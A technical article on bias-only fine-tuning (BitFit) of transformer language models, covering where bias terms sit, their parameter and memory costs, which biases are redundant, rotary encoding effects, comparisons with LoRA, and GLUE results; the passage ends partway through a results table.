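# Bias-only fine-tuning of transformer language models

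## What bias terms are and how they are trained alone

Bias-only fine-tuning adapts a pretrained language model to a new task by changing only its bias terms and leaving every weight matrix unchanged. Transformer language models consist mostly of linear layers. Each layer takes a vector x and computes Wx + b, where W is a large matrix of weights and b, the bias, is a single vector that the layer adds whatever the input. In BERT-base, which Google released in 2018, biases make up less than 0.1% of the 109 million parameters.

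Transformer language models learn in two stages. In pretraining, they learn to predict missing or following words in a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on examples of one particular task, such as film reviews labelled favourable or unfavourable. Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter, so a company with twenty tasks ends up with twenty complete models. In *BitFit*, Ben-Zaken, Ravfogel and Goldberg (2021) proposed training only the biases, and most later work starts from their method. They tested it on BERT and the related model RoBERTa, which are encoders. Encoders read a whole text at once and are mostly used to classify it. Later researchers applied the idea to decoders, which write text by predicting one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

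The idea is slightly older in computer vision. In *TinyTL*, Cai, Gan and colleagues (2020) froze the weights of an image classifier and trained only its biases, so that devices with little memory could learn from new pictures. With batches of eight images, their network needed 32 MB of memory for bias-only training and 391 MB for full fine-tuning. On a dataset of aircraft types, training the biases alone reached 63.2% accuracy, compared with 44.9% for retraining only the last layer and 86.0% for full fine-tuning. Cai and colleagues then added small trainable modules to make up the lost accuracy. Ben-Zaken and colleagues name this as the work closest to their own. They also cite Michel and Neubig (2018), who tuned the output biases of a translation system to fit its vocabulary to individual people.

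### The biases in one transformer layer

BERT-base represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers and passes these vectors through twelve layers of identical design. Each layer has an attention block and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block. In the attention block, three linear maps turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. Comparing a token's query with the keys of all tokens gives attention weights that sum to one, and the block's output for that token is the weighted average of the values. The MLP block processes each token separately. It widens the vector from 768 to 3,072 numbers, applies a nonlinear function and narrows it back to 768.

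Write x for the vector that enters the layer. In the notation of Ben-Zaken and colleagues, without the indices for the layer and for the parallel "heads" into which attention splits, the layer computes:

```
Q = W_q x + b_q        K = W_k x + b_k        V = W_v x + b_v
h1  = attention(Q, K, V)
h2  = Dropout(W_m1 h1 + b_m1)
h3  = g_LN1 ⊙ ((h2 + x) − μ)/σ + b_LN1
h4  = GELU(W_m2 h3 + b_m2)
h5  = Dropout(W_m3 h4 + b_m3)
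out = g_LN2 ⊙ ((h5 + h3) − μ)/σ + b_LN2
```

Dropout sets random entries to zero during training, and GELU is the smooth nonlinear function. The third and last lines of the block computation are layer normalizations. Each subtracts the mean μ of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation σ, multiplies entry by entry (⊙) with a trained gain g, and adds a bias. Each block adds its output to a running hidden state, called the residual stream, through the sums h2 + x and h5 + h3.

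Computing attention from the queries, keys and values adds no parameters, so each layer has eight bias vectors. The table matches them with their parameter names in the software library from Hugging Face, whose tools most researchers in the field use.

| Symbol | Position | Hugging Face parameter name | Length in BERT-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| b_q | query map | `attention.self.query.bias` | 768 |
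| b_k | key map | `attention.self.key.bias` | 768 |
| b_v | value map | `attention.self.value.bias` | 768 |
| b_m1 (also b_o) | attention output projection | `attention.output.dense.bias` | 768 |
| b_LN1 | first normalization | `attention.output.LayerNorm.bias` | 768 |
| b_m2 | widening layer of the MLP | `intermediate.dense.bias` | 3,072 |
| b_m3 | narrowing layer of the MLP | `output.dense.bias` | 768 |
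| b_LN2 | second normalization | `output.LayerNorm.bias` | 768 |

Ben-Zaken and colleagues describe b_m2 as belonging to the "second MLP layer" in one place and the "middle-of-MLP" in another. Both phrases mean the layer that widens the vector from 768 to 3,072. It comes second only because their numbering starts with the attention output projection, W_m1, which most accounts assign to the attention block. On the usual count, the MLP has two layers and b_m2 is in the first. The term "intermediate MLP bias" follows the Hugging Face name and avoids this confusion.

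Ben-Zaken and colleagues say in a footnote that the equations in the original 2017 transformer paper have no biases, and that their presence in BERT may be a lucky accident. The paper's attention equations have none, but its MLP formula has two.

### The procedure and the parameter count

BitFit attaches a linear classifier to the model's final vector for a special token at the start of the text, freezes every weight matrix W and every gain g, and trains the eight kinds of bias together with the classifier. The loss and optimizer are the same as in ordinary fine-tuning. Freezing the parameters takes a line or two of code, which turns off gradients for every parameter outside the classifier whose name does not contain "bias". This also freezes the gains, because their names end in "weight".

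After training, the user saves only the bias vectors and the classifier. One copy of the frozen weights serves every task, and new tasks can be added later without changing the earlier ones. Ben-Zaken and colleagues also imagined chips with the pretrained weights fixed in hardware and only the biases changeable.

Seven of the bias vectors in the table have 768 entries each and the intermediate MLP bias has 3,072, so each layer of BERT-base has 7 × 768 + 3,072 = 8,448 bias parameters. The twelve layers have 101,376, or about 0.09% of the model. At four bytes per number, the biases for one task take up about 0.4 MB, compared with roughly 440 MB for a full copy of BERT-base. A two-label classifier adds 1,538 numbers. Ben-Zaken and colleagues also tried training only b_q and b_m2, which have (768 + 3,072) × 12 = 46,080 parameters, or about 0.04% of the model.

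Biases make up a smaller share of the parameters in wider models. A layer of width d with BERT's proportions has 11d biases and 12d² weights, so doubling the width halves the ratio of biases to weights. Bu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Differentially Private Bias-Term Fine-tuning of Foundation Models*, counted the biases in many networks and found that they make up 0.094% of the parameters in BERT-base and 0.081% in BERT-large. In GPT-2, an early decoder from OpenAI, the share falls from 0.082% in the small version to 0.066% in the large one.

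### What the training costs

A user might expect that training a thousandth of the parameters costs a thousandth of the effort. It does not, and the reason lies in how gradients come about. Training alternates between a forward pass, in which the model computes its output and the loss (a measure of how wrong that output is), and a backward pass, which works back from the loss and finds for each parameter how the loss would respond to a small change. Take a linear layer with input a and output s = aW + b, one row per token, and let G be the gradient of the loss with respect to s. The backward pass has up to three things to compute at this layer:

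```
gradient of the weights:              aᵀ G
gradient of the bias:                 the sum of the rows of G
gradient for the layer underneath:    G Wᵀ
```

Only the first of these uses the input a. Bias-only training skips it and so does not need to keep a in memory after the forward pass. The bias gradient takes very little compute because it is a sum over token positions. Bias-only training still needs the third product, because the lowest layer of the network also has biases and the backward pass must reach them.

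Bu and colleagues count the operations needed for a batch of B texts of T tokens each and a weight matrix of size d × p. The forward pass takes about 2BTpd operations, the gradient for the layer below another 2BTpd, and the weight gradient 2BTpd more. The bias gradient takes only BTp. Full fine-tuning therefore takes about 6BTpd operations per layer and bias-only training about 4BTpd, so bias-only training should be at most 1.5 times as fast.

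Huang, Balashankar and Aminifar (2025), in *BEFT*, fine-tuned BERT-base on RTE, a small dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Full fine-tuning took 206.1 seconds and training all the biases took 144.9, which is 1.42 times faster. Training only one kind of bias, b_v, still took 132.9 seconds, although it trained only about a ninth as many parameters as training all the biases. Most of the time goes into the forward and backward passes through the network, which stay the same however few parameters change.

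The total memory saving is harder to estimate, but bias-only training certainly reduces the memory needed for gradients and optimizer state. AdamW, the usual optimizer, stores two running averages for every trained parameter, alongside its gradient. For BERT-base, these three numbers per parameter take about 1.3 GB in full fine-tuning and about 1.2 MB in bias-only training. But with long texts or large batches, more memory goes to activations, the intermediate results needed for the backward pass. Bu and colleagues cite an estimate for GPT-3, OpenAI's model with 175 billion parameters, of more than 3,600 GB for activations, compared with 300 GB for parameters and gradients.

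They report that bias-only training uses two to eight times less memory than full fine-tuning when both are differentially private. This kind of training clips each example's gradient to a maximum size and adds random noise, so that the finished model reveals little about any single example. Clipping requires the size of every example's gradient, which takes much more time and memory to compute for weights than for biases. Private full fine-tuning can take up to five times the memory of ordinary full fine-tuning, so the reported ratio overstates the memory saved by someone training without privacy. With RoBERTa-large on a dataset of question pairs, one pass through the training data took 119 minutes with private full fine-tuning. Freezing the weights cut this to 80 minutes, no longer storing the layer inputs cut it to 63, and using the freed memory for larger batches cut it to 43.

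Bu and colleagues call their method "activation-free", which is accurate for a linear layer by itself but not for a whole transformer. Cai and colleagues had already noted that the memory saving depends on the nonlinear function. ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, needs only one stored bit per entry for its backward pass, while smooth functions such as BERT's GELU need their whole input. The backward pass also needs the queries, keys, values and attention weights, as well as the input of each layer normalization. By a rough count, full fine-tuning of one BERT-base layer stores 5,376 numbers per token for the inputs of the linear layers (x, h1, h3 and h4) and 6,912 for the queries, keys, values and inputs of GELU and the two normalizations. Bias-only training can drop the first group, about 44% of the total. Both methods must also store the attention weights, which grow with the length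 of the text.

A method that avoids the backward pass through the main model should need less memory than BitFit, even if it trains more parameters. Sung and colleagues (2022) introduced such a method, ladder side-tuning, in *LST*. It trains a small separate network that reads the frozen model's intermediate results, and gradients run only through the small network. On T5, a family of Google models, it matched BitFit's average score with 5 GB less memory. *LST* also shows that training few parameters doesn't guarantee large memory savings. LoRA and adapters, two popular methods that train small inserted matrices, used only 26% less memory than full fine-tuning, while ladder side-tuning used 69% less with the same number of trained parameters. This still holds for newer and larger models, where *Ladder Up, Memory Down* (2025) attributes the high peak memory of LoRA-type methods to the activations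 they must store.

### Learning rates

Bias-only training needs a higher learning rate (the size of each training step) than full fine-tuning. Ben-Zaken and colleagues tried 1e-4, 4e-4, 7e-4 and 1e-3 for the biases, and between 1e-5 and 5e-5 for full fine-tuning. With smaller rates, training took very long to converge on some tasks. The best rate for BERT-base ranged from 1e-4 on some datasets to 1e-3 on RTE. Bu and colleagues also found that biases did best with a larger rate in all their experiments. In non-private training, they used 1e-3 for biases and 5e-5 for the full model with RoBERTa, and 2e-3 for biases and 1e-4 or 2e-4 for the full model with GPT-2. Comparing the two methods at the same rate will therefore probably make bias-only training look worse than it is.

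With the larger learning rates, BitFit converged within eight epochs on most tasks and needed up to twenty on the others. A bias-only step saves at most a third of the computation, so a run that needs 50% more epochs than full fine-tuning saves no time, though it still saves the same amount of storage.

### Models without biases

BitFit requires a model that has biases. BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 have them, as does OPT, a family of open decoders that Meta released in 2022. Many later decoders do not, and Huang and colleagues list LLaMA, DeepSeek-Coder and Gemma 2 among the models that leave biases out of their attention blocks. A model can also have biases in some places and not others, so it helps to print the parameter names before planning a run.

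If a model's layers lack bias terms, they can be added before fine-tuning. Bu and colleagues suggest giving each layer a new bias that starts at zero or at random values. Zero is safer because the model then begins training with exactly its pretrained behaviour. Training a new bias can work as well as training an existing one. If a layer already had a bias, adding a second one that starts at zero and training only that would give the same result as training the first, as long as the optimizer does not use weight decay, a common option that pulls parameters towards zero. Huang and colleagues' 2026 presentation slides include the necessary code, a dozen lines that define a linear layer with a frozen weight matrix and a trainable bias vector initialized to zero.

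Bias-only fine-tuning trains very few parameters. LLaMA-2-7B, a Meta model with about 7 billion parameters, has 32 layers of width 4,096, so adding a value bias to every layer adds 131,072 parameters, or 0.002% of the model. Bu and colleagues give a figure of 0.03% for adding biases to the model's layers more generally. A sparser variant adds one trained vector to the residual stream after each layer. This vector is often called a steering vector and appears mainly in work on reasoning and reinforcement learning.

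### Rival methods, software and training stages

The usual alternative is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). It also freezes W, but adds to it the product of two thin matrices, so the layer computes xW + xW_down W_up (with x as a row). The product's inner dimension is the rank r, and a higher rank means more trainable parameters. For a 768 × 768 matrix, LoRA of rank 8 trains 12,288 parameters, while bias-only tuning trains 768. A more important difference is that LoRA's correction depends on the input x, whereas a bias adds the same vector to every token.

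Three other methods appear in the comparisons. Adapters are small two-layer networks inserted between the existing layers. Diff-Pruning trains a correction to all the parameters and pushes most of the correction's entries to zero. Prefix tuning leaves the existing layers unchanged and gives each attention block additional trainable vectors to attend to, as if extra tokens came before the text.

BitFit needs no special software, but PEFT, the Hugging Face library for parameter-efficient fine-tuning, supports training biases in two ways. Its LoRA configuration has a `bias` setting that, according to Hugging Face's documentation, trains no biases, all of them, or only those of the layers that LoRA modifies. Choosing "all" combines LoRA with BitFit, which LoRA's inventors suggested as a way to gain some accuracy with little overhead. This is not bias-only training, and the setting has no effect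 on a model without biases. PEFT's documentation also has a page for BEFT, a method by Huang and colleagues that trains only one kind of attention bias.

All these methods specify which parameters change. The training data is chosen separately, and the early experiments used labelled examples of a single task. Instruction tuning trains a decoder on a wide mixture of instructions paired with good answers, so that it follows requests that were not in its training data. Preference tuning uses pairs of answers to the same request, with the better one marked, and makes the preferred answer more probable; direct preference optimization (DPO) does this with an ordinary loss function computed on the pairs. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers, and training reinforces those that receive high scores, for instance from a program that checks the solution of a mathematics problem.

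## What each bias can and cannot change

A bias's effect depends on where it is added in the transformer. In BERT, the key bias has no effect on the model's output, while the intermediate MLP bias can switch hidden units on and off. Several of the eight biases are also algebraically redundant with one another, so BitFit trains fewer independent quantities than its parameter count suggests.

### A worked example of attention

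In a small example, a single attention head uses vectors of length two and reads three tokens. Before any bias is added, the tokens have the keys k_1 = (1, 0), k_2 = (0, 1) and k_3 = (0.5, 0), and one of them has the query q = (2, 0). The head scores each key by its dot product with the query, so the scores are 2, 0 and 1. (Real models also divide the scores by the square root of the head's dimension, but this doesn't affect the argument.) Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by their total, which gives attention weights of 0.67, 0.09 and 0.24. If the three values are the single numbers 10, 20 and 30, the head outputs their weighted average, 15.8.

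| Bias added | Scores | Attention weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2, 0, 1 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | 15.8 |
| b_k = (3, 5) | 8, 6, 7 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | 15.8 |
| b_q = (0, 2) | 2, 2, 1 | 0.42, 0.42, 0.16 | 17.3 |
| b_v = 5 | 2, 0, 1 | 0.67, 0.09, 0.24 | 20.8 |

The key bias changes the score of key j from q·k_j to q·k_j + q·b_k. For a given query, the extra term is the same for every key (6 in the example), so it multiplies every numerator of the softmax and the denominator by the same factor (e^6), which cancels. The loss therefore does not depend on b_k, and the gradient of b_k is zero. Ben-Zaken and colleagues found no change in b_k after fine-tuning BERT, and they credit the theoretical observation to Cordonnier and colleagues (2020).

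*Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür, 2023) derives the same result and tests it on RoBERTa and the encoder-decoder model BART. Replacing every key bias with zeros, ones, tens or random numbers between −5 and 5 changed the final hidden states by no more than 0.0001, due to rounding errors, on 100 sentences from Wikipedia's article on machine learning. Replacing the query or value biases changed some entries by as much as 100. In a RoBERTa-large classifier of film reviews, random key biases left accuracy unchanged at 96.44%, while random query biases cut it to 70.07% and random value biases to 49.08%, which is no better than guessing.

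Freezing b_k during BitFit did not hurt performance either. BART-large summaries scored 40.67 without it and 40.66 with it on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. Freezing b_k cut the number of trained parameters by 11.1% for BART-large but only 1.3% for RoBERTa-base, where the new classification head holds most of the trained parameters. Namazifar and colleagues also pretrained a small GPT-2 from scratch with and without key biases, and the test loss was about 2.925 both times.

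Random value biases damage the model more than random query biases do, which has been taken as support for the view that b_v matters more than b_q. This is weak evidence for choosing which bias to fine-tune, because noise of the same size has different effects on the model depending on which bias it is added to, and a parameter that badly damages the model when randomized is not necessarily the most useful one to train.

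The query bias adds b_q·k_j to the score of key j. This term doesn't depend on the query, so b_q gives each head a fixed ranking of keys that applies to every token. In the example, b_q = (0, 2) adds 2 to the score of the second key and nothing to the others. This raises the second key's weight from 0.09 to 0.42 for the token in the table, and from 0.91 to 0.99 for a token with the query (0, 3). Keys are computed from the text, so the same query bias changes attention differently in different texts. But it cannot add a new relation between two tokens, such as matching a pronoun to its noun, because that would need a term that depends on both.

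A model could also learn this term through its weights. *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, a 2024 paper, proves that in attention without normalization, query and key biases either cancel or add terms that the weights could supply, provided the token vectors contain a constant direction. So the query bias may add nothing to what pretraining can achieve. Bias-only fine-tuning freezes the weights, so b_q is a direct way to add the term.

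The value bias never enters the softmax. If a_1, a_2 and a_3 are the attention weights, the output with a value bias is

```
a_1(v_1 + b_v) + a_2(v_2 + b_v) + a_3(v_3 + b_v)
    = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + a_3 v_3 + (a_1 + a_2 + a_3) b_v
    = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + a_3 v_3 + b_v
```

because the weights sum to one. The head outputs what it did before plus b_v, for every token and every text. During training, BERT also drops random attention weights, so the sum is one only on average and b_v passes through with some noise.

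### The exception for rotary position encoding

b_k cancels only if every key contains the same bias vector when it is compared with the query. This holds in BERT, where the vectors entering the first layer already contain information about word order. Many newer decoders, including the LLaMA and Qwen2.5 families, use rotary position encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position. The linear layer adds its bias before this rotation, so the model also rotates the bias by a different angle at each position.

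Write R_i for the rotation at position i. The key bias now contributes

```
(R_i q_i) · (R_j b_k)  =  q_i · (R_(j−i) b_k)
```

to the score between a query at position i and a key at position j. The right-hand side depends on the distance j − i, so it differs between keys and survives the softmax. Suppose each position adds a quarter turn, the query (2, 0) stands at position 3 and b_k is (1, 0). The bias then adds −2 to the score of the first token, 0 to the second and 2 to the third, which pulls attention towards the most recent token. Real models rotate many pairs of coordinates at different speeds, mostly far slower than this. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, give the general derivation. The query bias acquires the same dependence on distance, since its contribution becomes b_q · (R_(j−i) k_j).

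With both biases present, the score also contains the term b_q · (R_(j−i) b_k), which depends only on the distance between tokens. A model can use this term to learn how strongly each head should favour nearby tokens. Su Jianlin (苏剑林, 2023), in *The Amazing Effect of the Bias Term*, reported that combining rotary encoding with biases makes transformers better at handling texts longer than those in their training data (length extrapolation). He had not expected this result, because the common view was that biases play no special role in large models, and Google's T5 and PaLM had dropped them.

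The claim that key biases are useless holds for softmax attention without rotary encoding, but with rotary encoding it would hold only if the model added the bias after the rotation. Huang and colleagues prove that b_k is ineffective without including the rotation in their derivation, then add key biases to LLaMA-2, GPT-J and DeepSeek-Coder, which all use rotary encoding. In those models b_k can change the output, so its low scores need another explanation. Shifting attention towards certain distances may just not help much in classifying a sentence.

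### When a value bias equals an output bias

After attention, the model joins the outputs of all heads into one vector, multiplies it by the output projection W_o and adds the output bias b_o (W_m1 and b_m1 in the notation for BERT). A change δ in the value bias passes through attention unchanged and becomes W_o δ after the projection. Adding W_o δ to b_o has the same effect, so an output bias can replace any value bias. The 2026 paper *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* also counts value biases as redundant in multi-head attention.

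Conversely, a change δ in the value bias can reproduce a change ε in the output bias only if W_o δ = ε, which has a solution for every ε only if W_o is invertible. BERT and OPT have square output projections, and trained square matrices are rarely exactly singular. But a matrix can shrink some directions almost to zero, and producing a change along them would require a very large value bias.

Huang and colleagues show that a suitable output bias (b_o) reproduces any value bias (b_v), and they describe the two as equivalent. They also trained each on film reviews with OPT-1.3B, using five random seeds. The value bias averaged 93.1% and the output bias 93.0%, though the two scores sometimes differed for the same seed, by 0.8 points in one case. Such differences are expected because the gradient of b_v is the gradient of b_o multiplied by the transpose of W_o, so training follows different paths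 even where both biases can reach the same solution.

The equivalence fails in models where several query heads share one value head, a common way to save memory when generating text. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has a residual stream of width 3,584 and 28 query heads that share four value heads of width 128. Its value bias has only 4 × 128 = 512 entries per layer, and each entry is used by seven query heads. The constants this bias can add to the attention block's output therefore lie in a space of at most 512 dimensions, while an output bias can cover all 3,584. An output bias is more flexible in this model, but it has seven times as many parameters.

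### Does sharp attention make the query bias weak?

Huang and colleagues use the Jacobian of softmax to argue that BEFT should train b_v rather than b_q. This matrix gives the change in each attention weight for a small change in each score. Its diagonal entries are a_i(1 − a_i) and the others are −a_i a_j. In the models they examined, a query typically puts most of its weight on very few tokens, often the first token in OPT and the last in BERT. When one weight is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0, all entries of the Jacobian are close to 0. Small changes to the scores then barely change the weights, so changing b_q has little effect, while b_v bypasses the softmax.

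The derivatives are correct, but the conclusion is a heuristic. A derivative describes small changes, and nothing in training keeps b_q small. With attention weights of 0.990, 0.005 and 0.005, the largest entry of the Jacobian is about 0.01, but adding 5 to the second score changes the weights to 0.57, 0.43 and 0.00. Small entries also don't imply that a head is insensitive, because their effects can add up. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 100 tokens has no entry above 0.01, but raising the scores of half the tokens by 1 increases their combined weight from 0.50 to 0.73.

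The algebra also does not show which bias is more expressive, because neither can do what the other does. The value bias, b_v, adds a constant to the attention output, while the query bias makes a change that varies with the text. Huang and colleagues also cite work on gated attention, in which a gate after the value projection helped more than one after the query or key projection, and they treat a bias as a simple additive gate. The comparison is loose, because a gate multiplies its input by a number that depends on the text. The main evidence for b_v is its better scores in their experiments.

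### The MLP and normalization biases

The intermediate MLP bias b_m2 is added just before a nonlinear function. With ReLU, a hidden unit computes max(0, w·x + b), so it is active whenever w·x is greater than −b. Suppose w·x is −2, 0.5 and 3 for three tokens. With b = 0, the unit outputs 0, 0.5 and 3. With b = −1, it outputs 0, 0 and 2, so the change in bias has no effect on the first token, turns the unit off for the second and reduces its output for the third. A bias of −10 turns the unit off for all three. BERT's GELU behaves similarly, but more gradually.

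The narrowing layer of the MLP then adds each unit's output to the hidden state along a direction fixed in pretraining. Training b_m2 can therefore change whether and how strongly a BERT-base layer uses each of its 3,072 directions for a given token, but not the directions or the pattern w that each unit responds to.

LLaMA and many other recent decoders use gated MLPs, in which the output of one linear map passes through a nonlinear function to produce a gate, which multiplies the output of a second linear map. A bias on the first map moves the switching point as before. A bias on the second map adds its value multiplied by the gate, so its effect also varies from token to token.

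The output biases b_m1 and b_m3 come after the nonlinear steps of their blocks, so they add constants to the residual stream. GPT-2 and LLaMA are pre-norm models, which normalize only the copy of the stream that each block reads, so the constants stay in the stream up to the last layer. BERT is a post-norm model, which normalizes the stream itself after each addition. This divides the constant by a standard deviation that differs between tokens, so the effect of even these simple biases depends slightly on the text.

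A normalization bias passes into a linear layer, which turns it into another constant: W(n + b_LN) + b equals Wn + (W b_LN + b). In a pre-norm model that is the whole story, and the bias of the next linear layer can absorb b_LN. In BERT the normalized vector also goes straight into the next residual sum, so a second bias has to supply that part. For a change δ, BERT's biases obey these identities:

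```
b_v   + δ   has the same effect as   b_m1 + W_m1 δ
b_LN1 + δ   has the same effect as   b_m2 + W_m2 δ  and  b_m3 + δ
b_LN2 + δ   has the same effect as   b_q + W_q δ,  b_v + W_v δ  and  b_m1 + δ
                                     in the next layer
```

After the last layer, the bias of the linear layer that takes the final vector as input fills this role. The identities do not account for dropout. Since b_k does nothing, b_q, b_m1, b_m2 and b_m3 can express everything that BitFit can in a BERT layer. Those four have 5,376 entries per layer in BERT-base, compared with 8,448 for all eight. Dropping the other four may still change how training goes, because two biases that act in the same direction together take a larger step than one.

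### Layer-wise vectors

Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025), in *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, add a steering vector after every layer. In a pre-norm model, each layer ends by adding W_m3 h4 + b_m3 to the stream, so adding a further vector s gives the same result as replacing b_m3 with b_m3 + s. A layer-wise bias vector is therefore equivalent to an output bias on the MLP, and using one in LLaMA or Qwen adds a parameter that GPT-2 already has. In BERT, where a layer ends with a normalization, the same vector is a change in b_LN2. Gemma 2 normalizes the MLP's output before adding it to the stream. A bias inside its MLP would go through that normalization, so the vector has to be added afterwards.

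Gröger and colleagues train the same kind of vector, which they call a shift adapter, and present it as distinct from bias training. This is true for the models they use, because 13 of the 18 have no biases and the other five, all from the Qwen2.5 family, have only query, key and value biases. They prove that no change to a block's attention parameters, whether biases or weights, can add the same nonzero vector to the block's output for every input.

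The proof assumes that such a change exists and multiplies the block's input by a huge number. The models normalize each vector to a standard size before attention, so the attention output stays the same while the residual stream grows. The attention output is then too small relative to the stream to affect the MLP, so attention must be adding the constant. But then the MLP must give the same output with or without the constant in its input, for every input. That is possible only if the constant is zero or the MLP's output never varies.

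The theorem covers pre-norm blocks, which 16 of the 18 models have. It concerns exact equality over all nonzero hidden states, including many that no text would produce, so a value bias might come close to a layer-wise vector on ordinary text. The contrast does not extend to models such as GPT-2, where full BitFit includes the layer-wise vector as a special case.

### Constant additions and LoRA

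In a single linear layer, changing the bias does not change the difference between the outputs for two inputs x_1 and x_2, which is W(x_1 − x_2). For example, if the final layer of a classifier gives three film reviews scores of 3, 1 and −1, a bias can move the cutoff between favourable and unfavourable, but the reviews stay in the same order. LoRA adds a matrix ΔW to W, so the difference becomes (W + ΔW)(x_1 − x_2) and the order can change.

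In a deep network the limit is much less strict, because later layers process the constant together with the text. In one test by Gröger and colleagues, each letter of the alphabet is assigned an arbitrary word, and the model must answer with the word for the first letter of its input. Training one vector per layer, the same for all 26 letters, worked as well as LoRA, so the frozen layers must have turned the same additions into 26 different answers. This processing also makes trained vectors hard to interpret. Sinii and colleagues interpret theirs by finding the words each vector points towards, but caution that later layers may transform the signal into something else.

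LoRA itself contains a bias. If z is the vector entering a layer and μ is its average over many texts, LoRA's contribution splits into

```
ΔW z  =  ΔW μ  +  ΔW (z − μ)
```

The first term is a constant and the second depends on the text, which is why Sinii and colleagues call LoRA "adaptive steering vectors". Gröger and colleagues took trained LoRAs on 18 models and 17 tasks and kept only the constant term, which turns LoRA into a set of new biases on every linear layer. The models retained 85% of the accuracy gained from LoRA.

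The constant was not necessarily responsible for 85% of the gain, because models that kept only the text-dependent term still retained 61% of it, or 84% and 75% when the constant was removed in two other ways. Either term alone is nearly enough on most of these tasks, which involve things like answering commonsense questions and identifying article topics, and which the pretrained model can already do to a large extent. On the two tests with arbitrary rules, the letter table and a cipher, the constant alone kept 74% of the gain and the text-dependent term alone kept 26%. Vectors trained directly, one per layer, reached a mean accuracy of 74.6% on the 17 tasks, compared with 74.5% for LoRA and 62.0% for the untouched models. Full fine-tuning reached only 71.8% in the same set-up, so those tasks may be poorly suited to revealing any advantage of training more parameters.

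### What random networks can learn from biases alone

*Expressivity of Neural Networks with Random Weights and Learned Biases* (Williams, Ryoo and colleagues, 2024) shows that choosing only the biases can, with high probability, make a wide enough network with random weights approximate any continuous function. The network has one hidden layer and computes the sum over hidden units of A_i φ(B_i x + b_i), where the weights A and B are drawn uniformly from a fixed interval and only the biases b_i change. The function φ must be continuous and exactly zero below some threshold, as ReLU is, and networks of this form must be able to approximate any continuous function when every individual parameter is kept within a smaller interval. Then, for any continuous target function on a bounded, closed set of inputs, any error tolerance and any probability below one, there is a finite number of hidden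 units for which, with at least that probability, some choice of biases brings the random network within the tolerance. The result extends to one-hidden-layer networks with a residual connection if input and output have the same dimension.

The proof starts from classical theorems, which guarantee that some ordinary trained network approximates the target. A wide enough random network almost certainly contains, for each unit of that trained network, a unit with nearly the same weights. Very negative biases switch off all the other units.

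The proof requires enormous widths. Suppose the input and output both have BERT-base's 768 dimensions, so each hidden unit has 1,536 weights, and suppose each weight has a one-in-ten chance of landing close enough to its target. Only one random unit in 10^1536 would match a given unit, and an MLP block in BERT-base has 3,072 units. Williams and colleagues say the proof overestimates the necessary width by orders of magnitude. They offer it as an existence result and make no claim about how width should scale.

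Their experiments needed far less. With 32,000 hidden units and a single set of random weights, they trained a separate bias vector for each of seven image-classification tasks, such as recognizing handwritten digits. On most tasks, the results were close to those of a fully trained network of the same size, which had about 25 million trainable parameters. They were clearly worse on one task, a set of Japanese characters. In a smaller network of 10,000 units, learned biases reached 93.4% on handwritten digits, while only choosing which units to keep reached 91.9%, so the finer adjustments that biases allow also helped somewhat. The size of the frozen weights still mattered in recurrent networks, which feed their output back into themselves. Bias training failed to produce a sustained oscillation when the random weights were too small, whereas full training worked with any starting size.

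None of this settles what BitFit can do in a pretrained transformer. The theorem does not cover attention or layer normalization, and GELU does not meet its assumptions because it is not exactly zero over any range of inputs. A pretrained model also has a fixed width and trained weights rather than random ones, which probably helps on tasks close to its training data and could hurt elsewhere. Most importantly, the theorem proves only that good biases exist, not that gradient descent will find them or that biases fitted to a thousand examples will work on new ones.

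Success with bias-only fine-tuning does not by itself show that a model already had the ability, because random networks have learned to recognize handwritten digits when only their biases were trained. Sinii and colleagues adopt the working assumption that a steering vector can only amplify features the network already has, so they take its success as a sign that the pretrained model could already reason. Ben-Zaken and colleagues similarly interpret BitFit as exposing knowledge from pretraining. Sinii and colleagues may still be right about their models, but the evidence has to come from what the pretrained model can do before fine-tuning.

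## Comparisons with full fine-tuning on BERT-type models

Ben-Zaken and colleagues first claimed that bias-only training can match full fine-tuning. They compared the two methods on GLUE, a standard collection of nine English language tasks, but left out WNLI because BERT models do no better on it than a program that always gives the most common answer. On each of the other eight tasks, they trained BERT-base, BERT-large and RoBERTa-base with five random seeds and averaged the scores. They tried four learning rates per method for the two BERT models, but for RoBERTa-base they used only 1e-4 for bias-only training and 1e-5 for full fine-tuning.

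| Model | Data | BitFit | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | validation | 82.4 | 82.3 |
| BERT-large | validation | 84.2 | 84.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | validation | 84.6 | 85.3 |
| BERT-large | test | 80.9 | 81.5 and 81.8 |

BitFit's lead of 0.1 points on the BERT models depends on how the scores are averaged. The published averages count the two validation sets of MNLI, one of the GLUE tasks, as a single task. Counting them separately puts full fine-tuning ahead by 0.1 on both models. The averages also mix accuracies with correlations and F1 scores (which combine precision and recall), so a difference of 0.1 means very little, and the BERT validation results are a tie.

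BitFit did less well on the GLUE test set, which has secret labels and is scored through a website. It was 0.6 to 0.9 points behind full fine-tuning, and slightly behind Diff-Pruning (81.5) and adapters (81.1), which train more parameters. The comparison figures come from the papers that introduced those two methods, so differences in training set-up may explain part of the gap. The Diff-Pruning paper also reported a validation score of 84.8 for full fine-tuning of BERT-large, compared with 84.1 in the runs by Ben-Zaken and colleagues. BitFit scores below that stronger baseline on validation data too, although some of the difference comes from the QNLI task, whose data changed between the two papers.

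### Small and large training sets

The table below shows a pattern that the averages hide. The last three columns give BitFit's score minus that of full fine-tuning on the validation data, and the rows list the tasks from the smallest training set to the largest.

| Task | What the model judges | Training examples | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | whether one sentence follows from another | 2,500 | +1.8 | +1.3 | +0.4 |
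| MRPC | whether two news sentences are paraphrases | 3,700 | +1.4 | +1.0 | −0.5 |
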